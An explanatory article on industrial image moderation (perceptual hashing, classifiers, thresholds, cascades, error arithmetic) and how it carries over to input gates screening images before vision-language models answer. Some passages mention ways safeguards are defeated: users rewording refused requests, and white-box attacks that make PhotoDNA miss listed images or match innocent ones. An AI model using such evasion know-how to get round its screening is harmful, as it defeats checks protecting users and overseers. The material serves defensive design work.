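# What industrial image moderation teaches about screening images before a multimodal AI model answers

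## What does an image moderation system do, and how does an input gate differ?

Image moderation is the checking of users' pictures by an online platform against its own rules and the law, either at upload or after publication. Social networks, marketplaces and photo-sharing sites all do it, and the big ones do most of it by machine. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, more than any workforce could look at. For most kinds of violation, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), software finds over 90% of the content that the company acts on before any user reports it. (Violations that nobody ever found don't enter into that figure.)

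AI companies now receive users' pictures too, but for a different purpose. For example, someone photographs a rash or a broken boiler and asks what to do about it. A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text, and some VLMs can also draw or edit images. Companies that run VLMs often put an input gate in front of them, which checks the user's image and text before the model produces anything. Many also add an output check, which examines the model's response before the user sees it. The tools used in these checks come largely from moderation, though the job has changed in several ways.

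### One photo on a platform

Suppose a man photographs a hunting rifle on his kitchen table and posts it to a social network with the caption "Cleaning day". The network bans gun sales but allows pictures of guns.

Hash matching usually comes first. Software computes a short fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already judged to break a rule. Platforms generally use a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits the picture, so near-copies match as well. Platforms use both their own lists and shared ones. *Common Automation Models*, an overview from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), names two organizations that keep shared lists: the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and an industry forum against terrorism. Matching works best for images that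 no context could excuse, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the standard example. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* cites Google's estimate that about 90% of the imagery the company reports to NCMEC is already known. Hash matching cannot catch the rifle photo, a novel image that is an hour old and on no list.

The image then goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely an image, or an image with text, is to break a rule, normally with a separate score for each rule. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories. Only six of the categories cover images. The other seven, which include hate, harassment and illicit advice, apply only to text, so a hateful cartoon posted without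 text would get no hate score from the drawing. Classifiers also make errors that no person would make. TSPA gives the example of Facebook's software mistaking photographs of onions for nude body parts.

Suppose the rifle post scores 0.55 for "weapon sale". What happens next depends on a threshold, the score at which the system acts. For hashes, the threshold is the distance between two fingerprints at which they count as a match. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that makes the prediction and a separate system that acts on it, which can delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. A network might delete posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a person. Sending a post to a person is a form of escalation, which means passing an uncertain or serious case to a human or to a check that takes more resources.

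The rifle post therefore goes to a reviewer, who reads the caption, sees no offer to sell, and leaves the post up. If the case had been harder, the reviewer could have passed it to subject specialists, as Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes. Reviewers' decisions also serve as training examples for the next version of the classifier. If the software had deleted the post, the man could have appealed. Meta is now moving towards enforcement in which AI acts first, but according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), users can still appeal, and people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

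### From written policy to a score

The score of 0.55 is the result of a long process. A rule such as "no weapon sales" starts as a paragraph of policy. Staff expand it into guidelines with examples and edge cases, annotators label thousands of posts by those guidelines, and engineers train a classifier to reproduce the labels and then choose its thresholds. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calls this work operationalisation. A random sample of posts contains too few rare violations for a classifier to learn from. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore used active learning to build an OpenAI text filter, meaning that the half-trained model helped to pick the items most worth labelling next. The process is slow to change. Annotators disagree, and when the policy changes, the old labels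 no longer match it. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling is often impractical.

Newer systems don't rely on a set of labelled examples. The operator gives a language model the written policy and the item and asks for a verdict, so changing a rule only requires editing the text. But small changes in wording or layout, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can change the verdicts, and there is no large body of labelled examples to average out a misreading. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. The model can also be slow and costly to run.

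*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply the policy they are given or just react to images that look risky. It showed models 265 images under varying policies, with about seven or eight prompts per image, chosen so that nearly every image was allowed under some policies and blocked under others. For example, a policy for medical education permits a nude photo that a family-safe policy forbids. The main score, out of 100, rewards a model only for handling these changes in verdict correctly. Llama Guard 4, a widely used open safety classifier, scored 1.6, and GPT-5.4, a general model that OpenAI has since superseded, scored 45.5. A small model that the researchers had trained on matched pairs (same picture, opposite verdicts) scored 72.1. It seems that putting the policy in the prompt does little unless the model has learned to follow the policy even when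 it conflicts with how risky the picture looks.

### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it flags an acceptable image or request, and it makes a miss when it lets a violating one through. The invented counts below are for a filter that has checked 10,000 images.

| | Truly violates | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 (false alarms) | 278 |
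| Let through | 20 (misses) | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that violate, 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate, 80 of 278, or about 29%.

Work on AI gates more often gives error rates. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a text gate that Uber runs in front of its AI agents, defines two. The false-blocked rate is false alarms divided by all acceptable items (198 of 9,900 in this example, or 2%). The false-approved rate is misses divided by all violating items (20 of 100, or 20%), which equals 1 minus recall. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.42 here. The same filter can have a false-blocked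 rate of 2% and a precision of 29% because violations are so rare in this example that the 198 false alarms outnumber the 80 violations it catches.

Raising the similarity threshold cuts false alarms and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Meta gives an example with three pictures: a post with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that post with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. A loose match removes the truthful version along with the false ones, while a strict match lets the screenshot through. No threshold solves this problem, and *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, treats the right setting as dependent on the use.

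### The same photo in front of a model

Now the man sends his rifle photo to a VLM and asks how to store the gun safely with children in the house.

The first step can be the same as before. OpenAI, for example, runs hash matching against known CSAM and a classifier for new material on user uploads, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. The input gate then judges the image and the question. If they pass, they go to the VLM, which may still refuse, since developers train most VLMs to refuse harmful requests. If the VLM answers, the output check examines the answer, sometimes while it is still being written. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) re-ran a small guard model after every sentence so that it could stop a harmful reply before it was finished.

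The order varies between products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an image generator in which a language model checks the request against policy and can refuse it before the image system receives anything. A second model, which reads both text and pictures, then checks everything going into the generator, and the finished image before the user sees it.

If the man had asked how to make the rifle fire automatically, any stage that looks only at the picture would have returned the same result, because the picture would have been the same.

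### What changes between the two

An input gate has to decide while the user waits for a reply, whereas the platform's reviewer could take an hour over the rifle, with the post either up or held back in the meantime. Pal and colleagues wanted verdicts from their text gate in under 100 milliseconds, and they gave up some safety to get them. The model they deployed took 95 milliseconds at the median and wrongly approved 15% of generic attacks. Another candidate wrongly approved only 7%, but it took 150 milliseconds and blocked slightly more legitimate requests. Similar speeds seem possible with images. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report that a compact NVIDIA model takes 76 milliseconds to check an image with text when handling one request at a time.

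The slower option is a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Na found that one such guard took about 150 times as long as a guard that gives its verdict in a single pass. The reasoning did not improve accuracy on replies, but it did on requests, with an F1 of 78.7 against 75.9 (on a scale of 100) and most of the gap on image-only items. A request needs checking only once per turn, while a streamed reply needs checking repeatedly, so if there is any time to spare for slow checks, the input gate looks like the better place for them.

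A platform removes a picture mostly to keep other people from seeing it. A picture sent to a VLM isn't shown to other people, and the sender already has it, so the danger lies mostly in what the model will say or make. A gory news photograph that a social network would hide may be fine to ask about, while an ordinary photo of a door lock may not be. CSAM is the clear exception, because the image itself is illegal. NCMEC names generative AI services among those that should use hashing or image classifiers to detect it.

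An input gate has to judge an image together with the request and whatever the user said earlier, because a harmful question may arrive five turns after an innocent picture. Judging the image and the request together is called joint judgement. Platforms face a mild form of this problem with captions and memes. Meta (2022) observed that people instinctively combine words and pictures, while most AI without special training reads only one or the other. Recent guard models consider both. The one from Singh and colleagues reads the prompt, the image and the model's reply as one context. *SingGuard* (2026) gives the reason for including the reply, which is that an answer can look innocuous until one sees the picture it refers to. On two tests in which the danger depends on both picture and text, the Singh model averaged an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the best competing model. However, it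 accepts only one image at a time, so it cannot handle a scanned contract of several pages.

Finally, an input gate has more possible responses than a platform's moderation system. A platform can delete a post, demote it, restrict the account or take no action. An AI service can refuse, answer only the safe part of the request, ask the user what the picture is for, or send the case to a stronger check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using a stronger check for subjects such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers flag relevant content and a reasoning model then determines the best response.

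In *SHIELD*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) built a gate around this wider choice. It sorts each image and request into one of 45 categories and adds an instruction to block, reframe or forward, and a short list of dos and don'ts. The instruction is part of the VLM's prompt, so even "block" depends on the VLM following it. They tested the gate on five open models with 500 attack examples. For LLaVA 1.6, which has no safety training, harmful answers fell from 71% to 52%. For Llama 3.2, which has such training, useless answers that neither complied nor refused fell from 73% to 36%, but harmful ones doubled from 6% to 12%. The paper reports consistent improvement, but its own figures don't quite support that. Giving an already cautious model alternatives to a flat refusal can evidently make it less cautious.

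The gate also has no reviewer who can correct a wrong refusal within seconds, though the user can reword the question and send it again. An attacker can do the same, and Pal and colleagues plan for one who can query the system without limit and read every response.

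## How does hash matching recognise known images, and how often is it wrong?

The kind of hash determines which images count as the same. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, is calculated from the file's bytes, and changing a single byte gives a completely different result. It therefore finds only exact copies, as Ofcom points out. Copies of a picture rarely stay exact for long. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, describe how people add watermarks or text to abuse images and the services that carry them convert the files as a side effect. A photo saved again in another format looks the same, but its new MD5 hash bears no relation to the old one.

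A perceptual hash is computed from the picture as it appears on the screen, so it survives such changes. However, two different pictures can also have similar hashes. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who developed the PhotoDNA hash with Microsoft, explained in an interview with Fairbrother (2021), in *Digital Crime Scenes*, that the more alteration a hash tolerates, the less distinct it can be.

### From pixels to 256 bits

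Meta, then called Facebook, published its PDQ algorithm in 2019, so anyone can follow how it works. Davis and Rosen, in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, say that it owes much to an older public hash called pHash, and that the company wanted smaller firms to be able to find abusive images and share hashes of them. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* shows the steps in pictures, and *gopdq* (2026), a free implementation, follows the same ones. Here is what happens to the rifle photo, if it starts at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels:

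1. The software shrinks the photo so that neither side is longer than 512 pixels. It is now 512 by 384.
2. It discards colour. Each pixel becomes one brightness value, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
3. It blurs the picture and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values. The grain of the kitchen table disappears here, along with most of the marks that compression leaves.
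4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns. Some are broad shifts from light to dark across the whole picture, others are fine ripples, and each gets a number for its strength. In matrix form this is B = DADᵀ, where A is the 64 × 64 grid and D is a 16 × 64 matrix whose rows are cosine waves. B holds the strengths of 16 × 16 = 256 broad patterns. The software ignores the finer ones.
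5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers and writes 1 for every number above the median and 0 for the rest.

PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It also gives a quality score, which is low for pictures too uniform to produce a useful hash, such as a photo of a blank wall.

To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions at which they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures differ at about 128 of the 256 positions on average. PDQ's designers suggest treating a distance of 30 or less as a match. If a recompressed copy of the rifle photo differs from the original at 4 positions, it matches, and a photo of someone else's kitchen at distance 120 does not. (The distance between two good-quality hashes is always even, because the median gives each hash 128 ones and 128 zeros.)

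A 256-bit PDQ hash separates pictures less well than its length implies when its bits favour one value or vary together. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the distance between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of 8. A threshold of 30 would then lie about 12 standard deviations below the mean, and a chance match would essentially never happen. However, Dalins and colleagues found that some bits favoured 0 or 1, particularly in abuse images, and they suggest that pictures of one genre share a layout, as passport photos do.

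Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 real abuse images from ten police investigations, a collection of a kind that hardly anyone else has. They altered each image in several ways and measured the distance between the original and altered hashes. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images stayed within distance 30, and about 95% of the hashes didn't change at all. Most images with a line of added text still matched, as did nearly all those reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side. A large opaque logo in one corner stopped just over half of them from matching, and PDQ performed badly on cropped and rotated images, which its designers hadn't built it to handle. The test measured misses much more thoroughly than false alarms, in which the hash of an innocent picture falls within the threshold of a listed one.

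### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

PhotoDNA is older than PDQ, and platforms use it more widely to detect CSAM. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed a likely version from what Microsoft and Farid have disclosed. In this version, the software reduces the picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels and divides these into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block, it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers from 0 to 255. The hash is the list of all 144 numbers, or 1,152 bits.

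Two PhotoDNA hashes almost never agree exactly unless the pictures are identical, so matching depends on whether the distance between them falls within a set threshold. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two hashes. If all 144 numbers differ by 12.5, the distance is √(144 × 12.5²) = 150. Microsoft hasn't said what threshold it uses. Steinebach recommends one between 150 and 175. In a test on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, those thresholds matched about 99% of compressed or resized copies and produced no false matches. A search among 160,000 more varied photos produced none either. The closest pair of different photos was 221 apart, and both seemed to come from the same series of shots. Steinebach also warned that these tests were tiny compared with real use and that operators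 might need a lower threshold.

NeuralHash is Apple's 2021 design. A neural network turns the picture into a set of features, and a fixed matrix turns those features into 96 bits. Apple planned to run it on users' devices, on each photo being uploaded to iCloud. Apple dropped the plan after strong criticism over privacy, though the software is still on its devices. Like the other two, NeuralHash is not a classifier. Apple (2021) stressed that it had not trained NeuralHash on CSAM and that the hash can only be used to check whether two images are really the same.

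### Who keeps the lists

A hash alone doesn't show whether a picture is illegal, so a matching system depends on the quality of its list. For CSAM, the lists come mostly from child protection organizations: NCMEC in the United States, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Their analysts review suspected images and add the hashes of those that qualify.

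The first PhotoDNA list had narrow criteria. Farid told Fairbrother that every picture on the list released in 2009 showed a child under 12 and an explicit sexual act, and that human moderators had vetted each one three times. These criteria meant that nobody had to guess whether a teenager was 17 or 19. The list held 12 hashes when the developers were testing the software and later grew to 80,000. Lists are much longer now. Steinebach cites 300,000 images at the Internet Watch Foundation and another count of 29 million hashes, though the second count includes both cryptographic and perceptual hashes, and both images and videos. Farid still said that analysts can't keep up, because people produce new material faster than anyone can vet it.

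Companies also share hashes with each other. NCMEC mentions Lantern, a programme run by the industry's Tech Coalition, through which members share CSAM hashes and other signals. For terrorist propaganda, Davis and Rosen describe how Facebook removed an item, hashed it with several algorithms and sent the hashes to other companies through the industry's counter-terrorism forum. Sharing spares a small company from finding everything itself, but it also spreads any mistakes in the list.

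If someone adds an innocent picture to the list by mistake, every copy of it will set off a false alarm, however good the hash is. The companies that use the lists can't easily check for this. According to Apple, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organization in the United States that may legally hold CSAM, so Apple could not inspect the images behind the hashes. Because an organization might add wrong entries by mistake or under coercion, Apple planned to keep only hashes that at least two organizations, from countries under different governments, had supplied independently. This is a strong protection, but it excludes every image that only one of them has found. The worry about coercion is reasonable because, as Steinebach points out, a matching system will search for any other kind of picture if someone swaps the list.

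### A test on 202,599 faces

For years, nearly all published error figures came from the people who had built or deployed the hashes. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), who compared PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash on a million images, noted how little public evaluation there was. The most striking independent results so far are in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven.

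The researchers used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. At least 4,629 of these were duplicates or near-duplicates of other photos in the collection, so they should match. The researchers hashed every photo with leaked PhotoDNA code, measured the distance between every pair of hashes, and judged by eye whether the close pairs showed the same picture. They then projected the share of photos that would wrongly match at least one other hash in much larger collections.

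| PhotoDNA on unblurred faces | Distance 150 | Distance 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful matches | 1 | 32 |
| Photos involved | 2 | 64 |
| Misses | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Projected share of photos wrongly matched, 1 million hashes | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| The same, 10 million hashes | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| The same, 100 million hashes | 0.51% | 16.1% |

The closest false match was at distance 144, far below any that Steinebach had seen. Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 caught about a quarter of the missed pictures but produced 32 times as many false matches.

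The miss rates are harder to interpret. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel present them as contradicting the earlier finding of around 99% success at the same thresholds, but the two tests used different kinds of image pairs. Steinebach made copies by compressing and resizing a photo. The near-duplicates in CelebA include the same photo with a different filter, but also separate shots in which the person holds almost the same pose. A hash meant for finding copies arguably shouldn't match those separate shots, so 24.1% probably overstates how many ordinary re-uploads PhotoDNA would miss. It does show that images that look the same to a person are a much wider category than images that match.

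NeuralHash missed far more of the near-duplicates. When the researchers counted only hashes that agreed on all 96 bits as matches, it had a miss rate of 64.7% on the unblurred faces and made 12 wrongful matches, more than PhotoDNA made at distance 150 but fewer than at 175. They also blurred the photos, because people who share abuse images often hide the perpetrators' faces. Heavy blurring raised the number of wrongful matches to 270. They projected that with 100 million hashes, 5.46% of unblurred photos and 77.51% of heavily blurred ones would be wrongly matched. Apple's plan also allowed near matches, which would have reduced misses but increased wrongful matches.

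The researchers sent their findings to Apple and Microsoft before publication. Apple told them it had reproduced all of the results and was looking into solutions. Microsoft began discussions with them, and the researchers say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

Faces seem to cause the wrongful matches, as neither algorithm produced any in a separate collection of photos without people. On those photos, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits equalled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. On faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, and on heavily blurred faces 61 did. Unbalanced bits do less to tell pictures apart. If a bit equals 1 with probability p, two hashes agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for a balanced bit but 0.68 for one that equals 1 in 80% of pictures. The bits are also correlated on faces, presumably because portraits have much the same layout, with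 a bright oval in the middle and hair around it. If the bits had been just as unbalanced but independent, the first wrongful match among the unblurred faces should have come after roughly 12 trillion hashes, but it came after about 70,000.

The researchers tested no CSAM, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to it. They asked organizations that hold such material, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that the narrow range of images in CelebA (mostly frontal portraits, with more than 70% of the pictures showing white people) may have influenced the error rates, and that the rates for real CSAM might be somewhat lower. They found only one wrongful match at distance 150, too few to meaningfully check their projection for that threshold. They argue that faces are relevant because abuse images often contain them and people keep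 many pictures of them on their phones. As further support, they cite Meta's figure for errors that remained after appeals, which is low but not zero.

The experiment also differs from a real service in that it compared portraits with portraits, and I would give this difference more weight when predicting false alarms. A real system compares whatever users upload with a list of abuse images, and these two groups of pictures have less in common. Apple ran a test of that kind, comparing 100 million ordinary photos with hashes from NCMEC's collection, and got 3 false matches. It got none from about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. These results are far better than any from CelebA. But Apple ran the test itself, and the research group Open Privacy objected that outsiders know nothing about the photos it used. If they were mostly landscapes and meals, false matches would have been easy to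 avoid.

### One in 50 billion of what?

For a long time, the standard figure for PhotoDNA's error rate was 1 in 50 billion. The CelebA result of one wrongful match can look close to that rate or millions of times worse, depending on the unit used.

The 202,599 photos form about 20.5 billion possible pairs (202,599 × 202,598 ÷ 2). One pair matched wrongly at distance 150, an error rate of about 1 in 20 billion per comparison.

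But a service doesn't compare an uploaded photo with one other photo. It compares it with every entry on the list, and each comparison is another chance of an error. If p is the error rate per comparison and L is the number of entries, the chance that an innocent photo matches something is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, or roughly L × p when that product is small.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express p in "effective bits", meaning the length of an ideal hash, with fair and independent bits, that would produce as many wrongful matches as the real one. For PhotoDNA at distance 150 they get 34.2 bits, out of a nominal 1,152. An ideal hash of that length has 2^34.2 possible values, or about 19.7 billion, so p is 1 in 19.7 billion. (This is slightly below 20.5 billion because they left the duplicates out of the count.) Against a list of 10 million entries, the error rate per photo is then

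10,000,000 ÷ 19,700,000,000 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

If a hash errs once in 20 billion comparisons and each photo is compared with a list of 10 million known images, about one photo in 2,000 will be wrongly matched. A service that screened a million photos a day would get about 500 wrongful matches daily, or about 5,000 with a list ten times as long.

The old claim of one error in 50 billion seems to have meant a rate per image at first and a rate per comparison later. The number goes back to at least 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set requirements for a matching technology. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote the requirement to misclassify "an image" no more than once in 50 billion. Read literally, that is a rate per image, and it was a target, not a measurement. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, testimony to the US Congress, Farid (2019) then gave 1 in 50 billion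 as PhotoDNA's "expected error rate", with no unit and no method. Farid compared it with the error rate of a classifier that wrongly sorted about one picture in ten, and concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude, which only makes sense if both rates are per image. Two years later, in the interview with Fairbrother, Farid said that PhotoDNA hashes were distinct to about one in 50 billion and spoke of not misidentifying two images, which sounds like a rate per comparison.

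The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), a report on the law that lets messaging services scan for CSAM, puts false positives at no more than 1 in 50 billion "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to Farid's testimony, which describes no test. Steinebach found an even lower figure, attributed to an NCMEC study, of fewer than one false positive in a trillion, and suspected that it mixed measurement with mathematical assumptions.

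The false-match rate for an upload depends heavily on whether 1 in 50 billion is a rate per comparison or per image. If it is per comparison, an innocent photo would match about once in 625,000 uploads with the 80,000-entry list and about once in 5,000 with a list of 10 million. If it is per image, the rate per comparison would have to be 80,000 times lower than 1 in 50 billion with the shorter list and 10 million times lower with the longer one.

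Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the requirement by many orders of magnitude. Their data on faces support this if the requirement is read as written, per image. If it is read per comparison, the data at distance 150 barely count against the claim. At a rate of 1 in 50 billion, the expected number of wrongful matches in 20.5 billion comparisons is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about a third. The figure of 0.05% also rests on a single wrongful match, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The evidence at distance 175 is much stronger, with 32 wrongful matches where 0.4 were expected, and it contradicts the old claim at that threshold on either reading.

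### Apple's thirty matches

Apple had promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion per year. No perceptual hash could achieve that rate from a single match, so Apple planned to do nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Until then, the encryption would have prevented Apple from seeing the matched photos or counting them. Past that threshold, Apple's servers could have opened low-resolution versions of the matched photos. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, a second hash would then have checked the matches to remove more errors before a person looked at them.

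Apple assumed a worst case of one wrongful match per million photos. This is about 33 times its measured rate of 3 in 100 million, though Apple called the margin two orders of magnitude. At the assumed rate, an account with a million photos would have one wrongful match on average. If errors are independent, the number of wrongful matches follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, and the chance of reaching 30 is about 1 in 10³³. A library would need nearly six million photos before that risk reached one in a trillion, which fits Apple's statement that it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one.

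But this protection collapses quickly as the error rate per photo rises. KU Leuven's projected rate for NeuralHash is 0.55% per photo when unblurred faces are checked against 10 million hashes. At that rate, someone with 10,000 portraits would expect 55 wrongful matches and would probably cross the threshold. I doubt that a real library would do this badly, because the researchers compared portraits with portraits. But I also doubt that false matches are independent. People take ten nearly identical pictures of the same child on the same beach, and if one happens to resemble an entry on the list, the other nine may match too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that requiring a minimum number of matches can greatly reduce false accusations, and they criticise NeuralHash itself.

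Counting matches makes sense for catching collectors. Farid told Fairbrother that people who trade in this material hold hundreds or thousands of images, so one recognised image can be enough for a warrant that uncovers the rest. Someone with a large collection would quickly have passed Apple's threshold of 30 matches, but someone with five known images would never have triggered the system.

### Hash matching in front of a model

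An input gate can't wait for 30 matches, because it would have to let 29 known illegal images through to the model first. The operator can instead refuse a picture after one match and require stronger evidence before closing the account or filing a report. If the match is wrong, an innocent user has one upload refused. Apple combined these decisions because it had designed a system in which it could not see the pictures, but most companies that run VLMs can see them.

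The check is also fast. In the police test, which ran on a laptop and started a separate program for every file, PDQ took about 0.08 seconds for most images, compared with 0.02 seconds for MD5. Dalins and colleagues regard that as close to the worst case. The 2008 requirements for PhotoDNA allowed two milliseconds per image. Either speed should leave time for other checks while a user waits. Several AI companies already match uploads against CSAM lists.

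Farid credits PhotoDNA with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received in 2018. This doesn't mean that 95% of the CSAM in circulation was already on a list, because PhotoDNA finds only known images. An input gate that relied on matching alone would also miss new images. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) showed that people can also deliberately make PhotoDNA miss a listed image or wrongly match an innocent one.

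No useful list of images could exist for most of the decisions an input gate has to make. The man with the rifle has taken a new photo, and there is nothing wrong with the photo itself. Suppose an operator listed it after the man asked how to make the gun fire automatically. The gate would then also block him when he used the same photo to ask about safe storage, and it would let the original question through if he took another photo from the other side of the table.

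## How do cheap and costly classifiers work in sequence?

A new photo that is not on any list needs a classifier, but the most accurate classifiers are often too expensive to run on every image. Platforms therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every image and forwards only the suspicious ones to a costly classifier. Forwarding an image does not harm its owner, so the cheap classifier can raise far more false alarms than would be tolerable if it deleted images itself.

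### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the costly one, and f the share of images that the first forwards to the second. The expected cost per image is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Let r₁ be the share of violating images that the cheap check forwards, and r₂ the share of those that the costly check then catches. Overall recall is

r₁ × r₂.

Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per image and forwards 3% of images, which include 95% of the violations. The second uses 100 units per image and catches 90% of the violations it receives. Together they use an average of 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4 units per image, compared with 100 for the second classifier alone, and their recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Even a perfect second classifier would leave recall at 95%, because it never receives the 5% of violations that the first one misses.

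The operator can recover some of the lost recall by forwarding more images to the second stage. If a lower threshold forwards 10% of images and keeps 99% of violations, recall rises to 89.1% (assuming the second stage still catches 90% of the violations it receives), and the cost rises to 11 units.

A cascade saves more when its first stage uses much less compute than its second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It screens text rather than images, but the same arithmetic applies. The first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and forwards about 10% of conversations, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. This is a much smaller saving than in the example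 above. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, so making it lighter would save much more than forwarding fewer conversations. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, a tiny classifier that uses numbers the main model already computes, and the redesigned system needs about an eighth as much compute.

### Layers that can each block

Companies also stack checks so that any one of them can block an item by itself. If two checks miss items independently, their combined recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), or 99.5% with the numbers above. However, a false alarm from either check also blocks an item.

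The table compares the designs on a million images, 1% of which violate policy. The costly check is assumed to wrongly flag 2% of the acceptable images it receives.

| | Cost per image | Violations caught (of 10,000) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly check alone | 100 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Cascade | 4 | 8,550 | 410 | 95% |
| Either check can block | 101 | 9,950 | about 39,900 | 20% |

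The cascade has so few false alarms because it acts on an image only if both checks flag it. The first stage forwards 30,000 images, of which 9,500 are violations. Violations therefore make up nearly a third of the images that reach the second check, compared with one in a hundred of those entering the first.

Both the 410 and the 9,950 are flattering. The acceptable images that reach the second stage are the ones that already fooled the first, so they are harder than average. If the costly check wrongly flagged 10% of them, there would be 2,050 false alarms and precision would be 81%. *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models*, a 2018 paper on cascades of ordinary image classifiers, shows the same effect: *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* (2018) reports that the later models were better overall, yet accuracy fell from each stage to the next on the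 images that the stage actually decided. As for the 9,950, real layers tend to miss the same images, so a second layer adds less than the formula promises. (OpenAI has measured the overlap between its own layers, which comes up later.)

ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok, has screened videos with classifiers both in parallel and in sequence. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's earlier system ran scoring models, similarity searches and hand-written rules in parallel. Precision suffered, and engineers struggled to set thresholds and trace errors. ByteDance then switched to a sequence in which a broad first stage flags possible violations and a single model makes the decision. In a simulation, adding that deciding model raised precision from 76.0% to 85.4%. The researchers then added a detector that compares each video with past violations, to catch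 those the deciding model had missed. Recall on these missed violations rose from 51.1% to 53.6%, but precision fell to 78.3%. That is a large loss of precision for a gain of 2.5 points in recall, though it may be justified for the most serious violations.

### Two thresholds instead of one

In the cascade so far, the cheap check can only clear an image or forward it. Many systems give it a third option, which is to block the obvious cases outright. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and a cheap score s:

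- if s ≤ τ₁, accept;
- if s ≥ τ₂, block;
- if s lies between them, ask the costly model.

With two thresholds, overall recall becomes b + m × r₂, where b is the share of violations that score above the upper threshold, m is the share that fall in the middle, and r₂ is the costly model's recall on the violations it checks. Suppose 40% of violations are blatant enough to block at once, 55% fall in the middle and 5% score too low. If r₂ is still 90%, overall recall is 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.90 = 89.5%, up from 85.5%, because the costly model can no longer miss the blatant violations. But it also can't correct false alarms above the upper threshold, just as it can't correct misses below the lower one.

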